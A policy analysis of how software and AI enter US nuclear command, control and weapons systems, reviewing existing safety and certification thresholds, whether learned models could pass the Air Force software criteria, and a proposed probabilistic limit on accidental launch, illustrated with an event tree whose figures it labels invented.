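# Minimum security and reliability standards for software and AI in nuclear weapons systems

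## Where software and AI enter nuclear weapons systems

A state's nuclear weapons enterprise consists of its warheads, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them, the systems that warn of attack and carry orders, and the laboratories and factories that build and maintain this equipment. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War and runs on analogue electronics. Governments are now replacing it with digital equipment, so that software does work that wiring, switches and people used to do. Some are also beginning to add artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

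In the United States, the Department of Defense owns the missiles, submarines and bombers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, builds and maintains the warheads. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is the military headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. The United States publishes far more about its arrangements than any other nuclear-armed state, so most of what outsiders know is about the American arsenal, and other arsenals may work quite differently.

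A fault would do its damage fastest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order. The American system has hundreds of components, among them satellites, radars, command posts and specially equipped aircraft. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes its five functions from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy:

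- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterising it, which means working out what is coming, from where and towards what
- adaptive planning, or fitting strike plans to the crisis at hand
- conferencing, which brings the president and advisers together to decide
- receiving and executing the president's orders
- managing and directing the forces

### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

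According to Hays, the United States would have 15 to 30 minutes of warning if an adversary fired a missile from another continent, and only a few minutes for some missiles fired from submarines.

Infrared satellites would probably detect the missile first, from the heat of its engines. American warning satellites have used automated recognition software since the 1970s to tell a missile's plume from the background. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then pick up the missile in flight, and computers would filter the clutter out of their returns. American practice calls for agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared and radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm alone. Many proposals for AI concern this detection stage, where a program could merge the sensor feeds or help to separate a real launch from space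 debris or reflected sunlight. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could also spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor.

If the warning holds up, officers open a series of secure conference calls. Early calls assess the data. Once the signs of a launch are firm, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense and the senior commanders. Computers carry the voices and data, and also shape the information under discussion. People who favour AI at this stage want it to support decisions by simulating how the adversary might react, or by pointing out options a tired staff might miss. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, gives another example in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials. In a nuclear war already under way, AI might track which targets other strikes had destroyed,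 which people could hardly do in real time.

The president then chooses a plan from a prepared library or an option that STRATCOM's planners have adapted to the crisis. A military aide carries the plans in a briefcase. The president proves his identity with codes on a card that he keeps on him or nearby. Most analysts want to keep AI out of this step, which also involves the least machinery.

Next, the command centre at the Pentagon turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. It goes out by several routes at once, including radio, satellite and the very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines. Software formats, encrypts and relays it. AI might one day detect jamming or disruption on a link and reroute the traffic before an operator could react.

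Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must confirm it and act together. Most American weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that blocks arming until the right code arrives. Hays sees a possible use for AI here, in checking authentication and monitoring the state of the weapon, though he is wary of it. Designers made these locks slow to leave time for human oversight, but engineers usually tune AI for speed.

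So a person makes the decision, but relies on information that software has filtered and combined at every earlier step. A rule that keeps a human in charge of the launch does not specify how good that information has to be.

### The always/never rule

Designers have long tested any change to this chain against the always/never rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders it (positive control) and never work otherwise (negative control). The official American term for the weapons' combined safety, security and control is surety.

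The "always" and "never" requirements can conflict. A permissive action link helps with "never", because a thief or a rogue crew lacks the code, but it slightly weakens "always", because a genuine order fails if the code does not get through. The E-6B aircraft has the opposite effect. Its crew can send launch commands to missile silos after an attack has destroyed the control centres on the ground, which helps with "always" but adds another route to the silos that somebody has to guard. Hays traces the tension to the late 1950s, when the United States first put large forces on alert and needed both mechanisms to prevent accidental use and an architecture that would guarantee retaliation even if the national leadership were dead.

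A single software setting can shift the balance between blocking false orders and accepting genuine ones, even when nobody adds or removes a safeguard. A program that rejects any incoming order containing an error would stop many false or damaged messages. But nuclear explosions disturb radio signals, so in a war the program might also reject a genuine order that arrived garbled. If an engineer loosened the error tolerance, the genuine order would get through, but a false or damaged one might too.

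This isn't always true. Better authentication could help both halves. Vaddi notes in ChinaTalk that the United States has moved away from the more sensitive explosives in its warheads, which makes an accident less likely and does not appear to obstruct an order.

The rule also does not cover a valid order that a president gives because the warning was wrong. The weapons would work when ordered and only when ordered, as the rule requires. Software in the warning chain could therefore contribute to a catastrophe even if every lock, code and two-person check worked.

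### The move to digital equipment

Digital replacement is most publicly visible in NC3. The Space Force is overhauling the ground systems that will handle data from a new generation of infrared warning satellites. The older early-warning radars already have digital signal processing. The Evolved Strategic Satcom programme aims to replace the current protected communications satellites by the 2030s, and its modular design is meant to allow machine learning to be added later. New aircraft will replace the E-4B, the ageing Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post.

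The Air Force and Navy must keep their existing missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3 running while they develop and deploy new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which cites an official estimate of $946 billion over ten years to operate, sustain and modernise the nuclear forces. The system will therefore combine old and new components for years. Some modern cyberattacks cannot reach analogue equipment, but Hays locates much of the growing risk at the interfaces between old components and new digital ones.

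The weapons are changing too, although less public information is available about them. The B61-12, a gravity bomb that NNSA finished producing at the end of 2024, has a guided tail and a digital interface that lets newer aircraft send it data. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NNSA was building digital systems into its manufacturing equipment as well as its weapons. A fault in a factory could gradually put the same hidden flaw into many warheads, though it would not launch a weapon.

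Software also enters through simulation, which is easy to overlook because it is far removed from launch crews. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so NNSA's laboratories judge whether ageing warheads still work using inspections, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and supercomputer models. An error in those models would mislead the people who vouch for the stockpile, which bears directly on the "always" requirement.

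In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress created a rapid capabilities programme at NNSA to develop new or modified weapons in five years rather than the usual ten to fifteen, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The shorter schedule probably leaves less time to find out how new digital components can malfunction.

### AI in use, under study and only proposed

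Public statements about AI in nuclear systems often mix existing uses with proposed ones, and few of these uses clearly exist today. Agahi describes American early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. Much of that automation is decades old and does not use modern machine learning. The closest to a confirmed current use of AI is in network defense. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, list NC3 cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is introducing AI. They add that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

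In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at NNSA's three weapons laboratories. This gives people who study warheads access to AI, but it does not put AI inside the warheads.

Other projects are still being studied or developed, nearly all of them for early warning. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi, who reports the last two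 projects, gives no performance figures for either, so it is hard to say how close they are to operational use.

AI has also been proposed for modeling escalation for a president, rerouting launch orders, checking the authentication of weapons and estimating which forces have survived a first strike. As far as is publicly known, nobody has fielded it for any of these uses.

STRATCOM's commanders have made stronger statements than this. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised NC3 and the nuclear forces, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor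 Vol. 30 No. 31*. But Correll's list also included advanced conventional weapons, and he did not link AI to any particular nuclear function. Hays finds that STRATCOM is exploring such uses and that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. This is compatible with the commanders' statements, since STRATCOM can intend to use AI before the government has said how far that use will extend.

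People who worked on the American policy never meant it to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether. In ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire, who helped bring the subject into the White House in 2021, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning and wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further and commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. New software is increasingly intended to inform those decisions, and the commitment does not define "critical".

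In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. These choices are sensible, but the section sets no level of performance that an engineer could test against.

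Later legislation has not clearly filled that gap. The fiscal 2026 act sets up a steering committee for advanced AI and calls for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Both measures are department-wide. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions describes none on AI. Congress had not enacted the fiscal 2027 act at the start of December 2026, though drafts dealt with autonomous weapons and AI procurement.

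### The other nuclear-armed states

Outside the United States, pledges are easier to find than facts about equipment. Britain and France adopted versions of the American commitment to human control in 2022, and China joined the United States in a shorter statement in 2024. None of the three has published a comparable account of the software in its command systems. Britain does have one safeguard on paper, the letters in which each prime minister tells submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost. Russia inherited Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built so that a launch order could still go out after an attack had killed the leadership. Outsiders do not know how much of it is automatic today. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, but it is unclear whether a machine or an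 officer would start it. India, Pakistan and Israel disclose almost nothing. Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its military "a well-kept secret", and that secrecy makes the pledges hard to check.

A new satellite link, a bomb's digital interface and a program that sorts missile tracks differ technically, but somebody must decide whether to admit each one to a nuclear weapons system. For some American systems, that decision involves certification, a formal finding by someone other than the developer that the system meets its criteria. The Pentagon classifies the directives that govern certification for NC3, and Hays warns that new satellite networks that may feed NC3 are entering service before anyone has settled how to certify them.

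## What a minimum threshold is, and which ones already exist

A certifier judges a system against a threshold, which is a stated level of performance or protection that the developer must show the system meets before anyone may use it. It must be possible for a system to fail the threshold, and an outsider must be able to tell when it has. Much of the official language about nuclear weapons describes a goal instead of setting a threshold of this kind.

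The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order that binds NNSA and its contractors, is intended to "prevent" unintended and unauthorised detonations. Under the order, prevention must remain a primary goal, even though the word implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed". The order also separates "threshold" requirements, which a weapon's design must meet, from "objective" requirements, which its designers only have to consider. A classified attachment gives threshold and objective delay times for the equipment that slows down an unauthorised user.

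A procedure works as a threshold only if it can produce a failing result and that result keeps the system out of service. The order requires designers to document their consideration of surety from the conceptual phase onward. That requirement is not a threshold in this sense, because a team could follow it faithfully and still design an unsafe weapon.

The value of a certificate depends on the criteria behind it and on any exceptions to them. The Department of the Air Force (2023) sets out design criteria for whole weapon systems in Manual 91-118. Its Safety Center certifies the design but does not have to check that the factory built the parts to match. A programme that cannot meet a criterion can apply for a deviation, and systems already in service do not have to meet newer criteria until they are modified. Two certified systems may therefore have met quite different thresholds.

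The thresholds in force take three forms. Some set a numerical limit on how often a bad outcome may occur. Some specify the system's structure, usually by requiring more than one safeguard. Others require the system to pass a procedure, such as an examination by an independent team.

### Numerical limits

The best-known figures are in the Energy Department's order, which replaced a 2023 version in August 2026. NNSA argues for these figures when it negotiates with the Defense Department over the "military characteristics" (the agreed list of requirements) of a new or refurbished weapon. The Defense Department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) contains nearly the same figures, plus limits for the period after launch. The Air Force adds limits for the aircraft and missiles that carry the weapons.

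| Event | Highest permitted probability | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the enabling signals | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | weapon lifetime | Department of Energy |
| Premature nuclear detonation in an accident, before the enabling signals | 1 in 1,000,000 | accident or exposure to abnormal conditions | Department of Energy |
| Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT after the explosive goes off at one point | 1 in 1,000,000 | one-point initiation | Department of Energy |
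| Premature detonation after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | warhead | Department of Defense |
| Accidental sending of the prearm signals | 1 in 1,000,000 | delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime | Department of the Air Force |
| Accidental release of a bomb or missile while the release system is locked | 1 in 1,000,000 | weapon station, over the system's lifetime | Department of the Air Force |
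| False confirmation that a guided weapon's navigation is valid | 1 in 1,000 | missile | Department of the Air Force |

The one-point limit applies to accidents in which something such as a fire or a bullet sets off the conventional high explosive around a warhead's core at a single spot. Such an accident must almost never produce a nuclear yield. The design has to achieve this without relying on any switch or lock, so software has no bearing on the figure.

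A software error could operate a weapon's safety devices without breaching either limit on premature detonation, because both limits apply only "prior to receipt of the enabling input stimuli". These stimuli are the signals and physical conditions that operate the devices, such as a uniquely coded electrical signal or the environment of flight. If a program on a bomber malfunctioned and sent the correct coded signal when no crew member had asked for it, the safety device would respond as designed. The weapon would still comply with the one-in-a-billion limit, which applies only to its behaviour before the signal arrives. The Pentagon's version is narrower still, since it counts only malfunctions of the weapon's own components.

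The Air Force's limit on accidental prearm signals covers part of this gap. Prearming is a reversible early step towards using a weapon, and the limit applies to the aircraft or missile that would send the signal. At one in a million, it is a thousand times looser than the limit for the weapon itself. The difference is partly justified because a false prearm signal alone does not detonate a bomb. Something must also release the bomb, and its sensors must detect that it has separated from the aircraft.

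How reassuring that is depends on whether the faults are independent. Suppose an aircraft carries one bomb behind a locked release system, and a false prearm signal and a false release each have a probability of one in a million. If neither makes the other more likely, the probability of both is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If a single software bug could cause both, the probability could be as high as one in a million. The manual therefore requires the unlocking function to be separate from the release function and from the other signals that control the weapon.

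These Air Force limits, and a stricter one in the same manual on the accidental launch of a missile, cover only "faults and failures" in the system, so they don't cover an intruder who deliberately sends a command. For launch and authorisation codes in transit, the Department of the Air Force refers designers to its Safety Center for unpublished numerical standards on unauthorised launch. It is also unclear whether the limits cover a program that runs as written but reaches the wrong conclusion from bad data, because an engineer could reasonably argue that nothing in the program had failed.

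### Structural rules

A structural rule avoids the need to estimate such small probabilities. The Energy Department's order requires a "positive measure" (a design feature, rule or procedure) to interrupt every credible sequence of events leading to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the high explosive. It also requires a second, independent measure that would interrupt the sequence if the first failed.

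The rule applies to work that NNSA and its contractors do on nuclear explosives, such as assembling or dismantling a warhead. If technicians connect an electrical tester to a weapon, one measure might be to use a tester that physically cannot supply enough current to set off the explosive. Another might be a switch inside the weapon that blocks the current, with technicians checking the switch before they begin. Two software checks on one computer would be much weaker, because a single crash could disable both.

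Under the order, designers should remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they should use engineered features, preferably passive rather than active ones, and rely on written procedures where engineering cannot do the job. This ranking tends to disfavor software, which must be running correctly to provide protection. The order treats two measures as a minimum and encourages more. It also recommends placing one measure as early in the sequence as practical and the other as late as possible.

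Specialist study groups judge whether the measures are adequate. The rule avoids a difficult calculation, but the groups must still make difficult judgements about which sequences are credible and which measures are independent. If an operation lacks the second independent measure but achieves adequate safety by other means, the under secretary for nuclear security can approve it as an exception, so at least a senior official is on record as having made the decision.

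The Pentagon's counterpart is a set of four surety standards, which apply to weapons in military custody and to the systems that deliver them. In the version that the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets out, positive measures must:

- prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or an aircraft jettisons it
- prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without an order from competent authority
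- prevent the same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones
- prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps without authority

The Pentagon rewrote the last standard in December 2024, citing its growing reliance on digital technology. The older wording required only "adequate security" for the weapons, as defined in a separate directive. Deborah Rosenblum, a Department of Defense official, said in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording makes a digital intrusion by itself a breach of a surety standard, even if the intruder never comes near a weapon.

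Under the instruction, however, changes to the standards do not apply until the Pentagon publishes implementing rules and the military services revise theirs. In May 2025 the Pentagon's website still had the 2014 implementing manual, last changed in 2021, with the old fourth standard. In July 2026 the Air Force's website still had a software manual that quoted the old wording. The digital standard had therefore probably not taken effect for Air Force software by then, more than eighteen months after the Pentagon announced it. The software manual did, however, already contain many criteria for digital protection.

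Even when they apply, the four standards are closer to goals than to thresholds. They do not specify how many positive measures a designer needs or how strong each must be, whereas the Energy Department requires two independent ones. The Pentagon's safety manual describes the result as "acceptable assurance" and leaves others to decide what is acceptable. All four standards also serve only the "never" half of the always/never rule, so a system that always failed to carry out genuine orders would satisfy them. The Energy Department has a separate programme, Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, that deals with sabotage intended to stop a weapon from working.

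The Air Force turns the standards into rules that an engineer can check. Its manual 91-118 requires that no single component failure, and no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts, authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon.

Small changes in wording matter in rules like these. The manual's February 2023 text barred any one operator from transmitting "the authorization or launch command signal". A guidance memorandum that September, valid for up to a year, changed "or" to "and". Read literally, the revised text bars one operator only from sending both signals, not from sending either one alone.

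### The Air Force's software manual

Each military department writes its own certification standards. The Department of the Air Force has a separate manual for software, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (Manual 91-119, 2020, last changed in August 2022), which is the most detailed public account of what a nuclear weapon program must prove. It contains both structural rules and required procedures, and usually pairs each requirement with the evidence that should prove a program meets it.

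The manual is organised around "critical signals", which run from an authorised person's action to the function that readies a weapon for use. They include the signals that authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, the safing command that returns it to a safe state, and the check that a guided weapon is heading for its authorised target.

Software counts as "nuclear critical" if it can start a critical signal, change its content or block a safing command. Software that only carries the signal does not count. The manual gives the example of a component that converts a prearm signal from one digital format to another. If encryption protects the signal and the component does not interpret it, the component cannot meaningfully alter the signal, so the Air Force does not treat the component as critical.

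This definition leaves out much of the software that might contribute to a catastrophe. A program that sorts missile tracks for early warning does not handle a critical signal, and neither does one that models an adversary's response for the president. The manual also exempts aircraft mission-planning software, on the grounds that an operator supplies the human intent by entering the target data. The exemption would apparently still apply if an AI system suggested the targets and an officer typed them in.

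For the software that does count, the main design criteria include the following:

- The software sends the final launch or release signal only after two distinct human actions that an operator cannot perform by accident. A single action is enough to withdraw consent.
- If it finds a fault in the critical signals that it cannot recover from, it stops those signals and returns to a known safe state.
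- It represents commands with bit patterns so different from one another that an error in two bits cannot produce another valid command.
- It does not try to repair a damaged prearm signal or authorisation code, except through mathematically deterministic error correction.
- It cannot rewrite its own instructions, contains no unused code and occupies the same places in memory every time it runs.
- Developers write new programs in Ada, C or C++. They may use commercial or open-source code only after reviewing its source code to the level that certification requires, with a special route for some operating systems.
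- General-purpose computers, such as ordinary workstations, stay out of any component that can affect a critical signal.

Many of these criteria are meant to ensure that the program running in the weapon system matches the one a reviewer has read. The manual applies the same principle to updates. Commercial companies often release software continuously, relying on their own automated tests. The Air Force bars this for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent reviewers. It also will not certify such software piece by piece, because two components that are safe alone may be unsafe together.

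The manual is less demanding about whether a weapon works when ordered. The Air Force generally counts the failure of a launch signal to get through as a reliability problem, but it counts the failure of a message withdrawing an operator's consent as a safety problem. According to the manual, no safety requirement will reduce reliability, and most will improve it. This is plausible for a rule such as checking memory for errors, but harder to accept for a rule that halts every critical signal after an unrecoverable fault.

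A developer modifying software that the Air Force has already certified may use the standard under which it was first written if meeting current development standards is not feasible. The manual's examples of such older standards include one from 1988.

### The search for unintended functions

Ordinary software testing checks that a program does what its specification requires. The manual's most demanding procedure, nuclear safety cross-check analysis, also looks for anything else the program can do. The examiners must verify that the system performs only authorised functions, only when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else". They also consider whether a developer might have planted a fault on purpose.

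The Air Force applies this analysis to any component that starts, affects or validates a critical signal. It also applies it to software that shares memory with such a component, because a fault in one program could affect the other. Less critical items, including much test equipment and navigation software, get a lighter independent evaluation that assumes any faults are accidental.

The examining team must be independent of the developer in its management, funding and technical work, and cannot belong to the same company. A member who leaves the team cannot join the developer's side of the same programme for three years or the length of the latest release cycle, whichever is longer. The team writes its own tests for sabotage and keeps them from the developer. Its defect reports should not reveal which test found each defect, since a dishonest developer could use that information to hide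 the next defect.

The team reads the source code, then tests the program on the hardware it will run on in service or on equivalent hardware. Finally, the team should rebuild the program from source and compare the result bit for bit with the developer's delivered version. A mismatch would show that the code the team had read differed from the code the Air Force was about to install. The team reports signs of sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

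This procedure is a threshold because a program can fail it. The Air Force accepts a final version for certification only if it meets every surety requirement or has an approved deviation. But the procedure does not produce a probability. A clean result means a competent and suspicious team found nothing, which is good evidence for a small program and weaker evidence for a very large one.

### The unfinished rewrite

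The Air Force Safety Center began rewriting the software manual in 2025. More than 80 experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government met for three days (Segura, *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*). The work took place at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico in early June, and the new edition was expected to be published later that year (U.S. Air Force, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025). On 13 July 2026, the Air Force's publications site still offered the 2022 edition.

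The organisers wanted the new criteria to keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements, and to give weapons programmes more flexibility. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the division, told participants that his team would help systems reach the forces "without slowing you down". An independent search for sabotage is almost bound to be slow, so the final text will show how much scrutiny the Air Force was willing to give up for speed.

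Neither Segura nor the 2022 edition of the manual mentions machine learning. As of July 2026, the Air Force's published position on learned models therefore has to be inferred from criteria that engineers wrote for conventional programs.

### Could a learned model pass?

A learned model consists of a fairly short program that does arithmetic and a file of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on a set of examples. Nearly everything distinctive about the model's behaviour comes from the weights. The manual's definition of software includes data files and external parameters that affect how a weapon system operates, so the weights almost certainly count as software.

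A small model could meet many of the criteria as written. Its developer could write the arithmetic in C, fix the weights after training and load them into the same memory locations each time. The model could not then rewrite itself, but a model that kept learning in service would not meet the criteria. Ordinary code around the model could require two human actions and give priority to safing commands. The same input would always produce the same output if the model had no random element and ran on a simple processor.

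The model would pass some criteria too easily. To show that a program contains no unused code, the Department of the Air Force prefers a test that confirms every statement has run. In a simple neural network, a single input runs nearly all of the arithmetic, so the network would get a perfect score that showed almost nothing about how it behaves on other inputs.

Other criteria would probably exclude a trained model. Developers must trace each safety requirement through the design and into the code, usually to a particular function. Training spreads a behaviour across thousands or millions of weights, so there may be no identifiable part that carries out a given requirement. The lowest-level components that start or pass on a critical signal must also have a single purpose. All source code, including code that another program generated, is supposed to be "intelligible and easily audited".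 A developer could argue that weights are data and not source code, but accepting this would exempt the part of the system that most needs an audit.

Cross-check analysis is the most difficult part. A reviewer can read a conventional program and find a branch that does something it should not, but nobody can read a large file of weights that way, so the team would have to rely much more on testing. The manual accepts exhaustive testing in one narrow case, for software that translates memory addresses, where a developer can try every combination. A team could also try every input to a model that took two sensor readings with 256 possible values each, because there would be only 65,536 of them. A model that took a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels would have 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number about 24,000 digits long.

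The manual does not specify whether rebuilding the software for the bit-for-bit comparison would mean confirming that two copies of a model's weights match or regenerating the weights from the training data. A team could easily confirm a match, but regenerating the weights would be much harder because small differences in hardware or in the order of calculations can change the result. The manual also sets no criteria for the training data, although anyone who altered that data could alter the model's behaviour without touching the code.

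Large language models normally run on general-purpose computers, which the Air Force keeps out of components that affect critical signals. A company that refused to hand over its model's weights would also struggle to satisfy the rule on reviewing commercial software.

Learned models could still be used in some parts of the weapon system. The manual allows frequent updates to software that is not nuclear critical, provided that this software only receives information from the critical software and never sends any back. A model that used a missile's status data to predict which part would wear out next could meet that condition. If its predictions were wrong, maintenance crews might waste time or miss a failing part, but the model could not send a command.

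A component that supplies navigation data normally needs the lighter of the two independent examinations. The Air Force waives this if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar. The program that combines them would most likely still need full cross-check analysis. But the manual's general design criteria apply only to software that undergoes one of the two examinations. Under a literal reading, a learned model could therefore serve as one of the navigation sources without meeting the rules on traceability and readable code. The Safety Center decides which requirements apply to each system and could insist on more, but the published text does not require it to.

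## Reliability: limiting the chance of an accidental launch

The published American manuals limit the chance of particular failures, such as a warhead detonating early or an aircraft sending a stray prearm signal, but not the chance that a president will order a launch because of a false warning. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a limit that would cover this case. Nuclear-armed states would agree on the highest acceptable probability of an accidental launch, such as one in ten million a year, and each would configure its command system to stay below it.

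Their argument has five premises:

1. The outcome is what matters, so a safety standard should measure how likely an accidental launch is, whatever equipment a state uses.
2. AI can make an accidental launch more likely even when people keep the final decision. It can produce false information with great confidence, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and intruders can tamper with it.
3. States will use AI in different ways, and the technology will keep changing. A rule about particular designs would fit some states badly and soon go out of date.
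4. Analysts can estimate the probability of an accidental launch for a given arrangement of AI and other equipment.
5. States can therefore set a maximum and change any arrangement that exceeds it, either by removing a risky use of AI or by strengthening the safeguards around it.

The main difficulty with Saltini and Pan's proposal is its claim that analysts can estimate the probability of an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan also don't define "accidental launch". Their own illustration begins with an AI system that produces false threat data and ends in nuclear war, so the term must include an order that leaders give in good faith on false information. The always/never rule does not cover such an order.

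Saltini and Pan do not derive the limit of one in ten million. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had exactly that chance of an accidental launch every year for fifty years, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 9 × 50 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 22,000. Saltini and Pan accept that even the lowest achievable probability might be too high.

### The model in reactor regulation

The proposal borrows from the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators at first told reactor builders which safety features to include, without working out how likely each kind of accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated those likelihoods with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts using this method list the events that could start an accident, trace what might follow and estimate the probability of each step. They often draw an event tree, which starts from the first event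 and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded its research on these methods after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Meanwhile, the industry pushed for performance-based rules, which set a required result and let the operator decide how to reach it. Saltini and Pan repeat the commission's example of a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, without specifying a rip cord or an automatic device. They want states to have the same freedom, so one might keep AI out of its warning system while another might use it with stronger checks.

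The numerical precedent they cite is weaker than they suggest. It is a 1986 benchmark under which a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. According to NRC (1998), the commission proposed that figure for further study, and its staff later concluded that they could not develop the guideline as framed. Another NRC paper from the 1990s describes the commission's safety goals as meant for general guidance and "not to make specific licensing decisions".

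Reactor regulators have come to rely more on probabilities. The NRC's *Part 53*, a set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants, gives probabilistic risk assessment a prominent role. The commission affirmed the final rule in March 2026 as a voluntary alternative to its older rules, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates. But it also kept some fixed requirements and the principle of defence in depth, which means layering safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. Saltini and Pan acknowledge this and want the same for nuclear command. The reactor experience therefore supports using risk assessment alongside structural rules much more strongly than it supports approving a system only because its calculated risk falls below a single number.

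### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep a human in the loop. Saltini and Pan object that this promise rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself but does not address more likely accidents. Operators may trust an AI system too much and pass on its mistakes, or distrust it and hesitate when they need to act quickly. The promise doesn't indicate how often either will happen, and they argue that it provides "little more than an illusion of safety" without a measured limit.

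*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a command chain that would be alarming even though a human makes the decision. AI handles everything from the first satellite reading to a confident recommendation to the national leader, who has no information except what the AI supplied. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes the leader's position worse.

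This shows that human control is insufficient, but it is still useful because a person with separate information and time to use it can stop an error that every machine has missed. Saltini and Pan propose that the United States and China add the limit to their existing commitment to human control.

### An event tree with invented figures

A simple event tree shows how an assessment would work. All of its figures are invented.

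Suppose that an AI program in a warning system produces one false report of a missile attack each year. Redundant sensors fail to contradict the report one time in 1,000. When the sensors fail, the officers on duty accept the report one time in 100. When the officers pass it on, the national leaders believe it and order a launch one time in 100. The probability that every check fails is

1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

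or one in ten million a year.

This one kind of false report uses up the entire proposed allowance. A full assessment would need a tree for every event that could start an accident, including failed chips, damaged messages and misread exercises, and would add up the results. The total will tend to be too low because it leaves out any events the analysts overlook.

Each figure also depends on which failures have already occurred. The officers' 0.01 is the share of false reports they accept among those that got past the sensors. Such reports are likely to be unusually convincing, so testing the officers on ordinary false reports would underestimate their error rate.

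Now suppose the program has been right for years and the officers have got used to agreeing with it. If this automation bias raises their figure from 0.01 to 0.1, the risk rises to one in a million, which is ten times the limit, even though the equipment works as before.

A common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, can do more damage. Put the officers back at 0.01 and suppose that 5% of false reports come from a fault that feeds the same false picture to every sensor channel. The sensors cannot contradict those reports at all. They still miss one in 1,000 of the rest, so their overall figure is

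0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.05

The chance of an accidental launch is now about one in 200,000 a year, fifty times the limit. Extra sensors on the same channels would barely lower that chance, because even perfect sensors would not reduce the 5%.

| Invented case | Sensors miss | Officers miss | Leaders miss | Chance per year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |
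| Automation bias | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Common cause | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 200,000 | 50 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |

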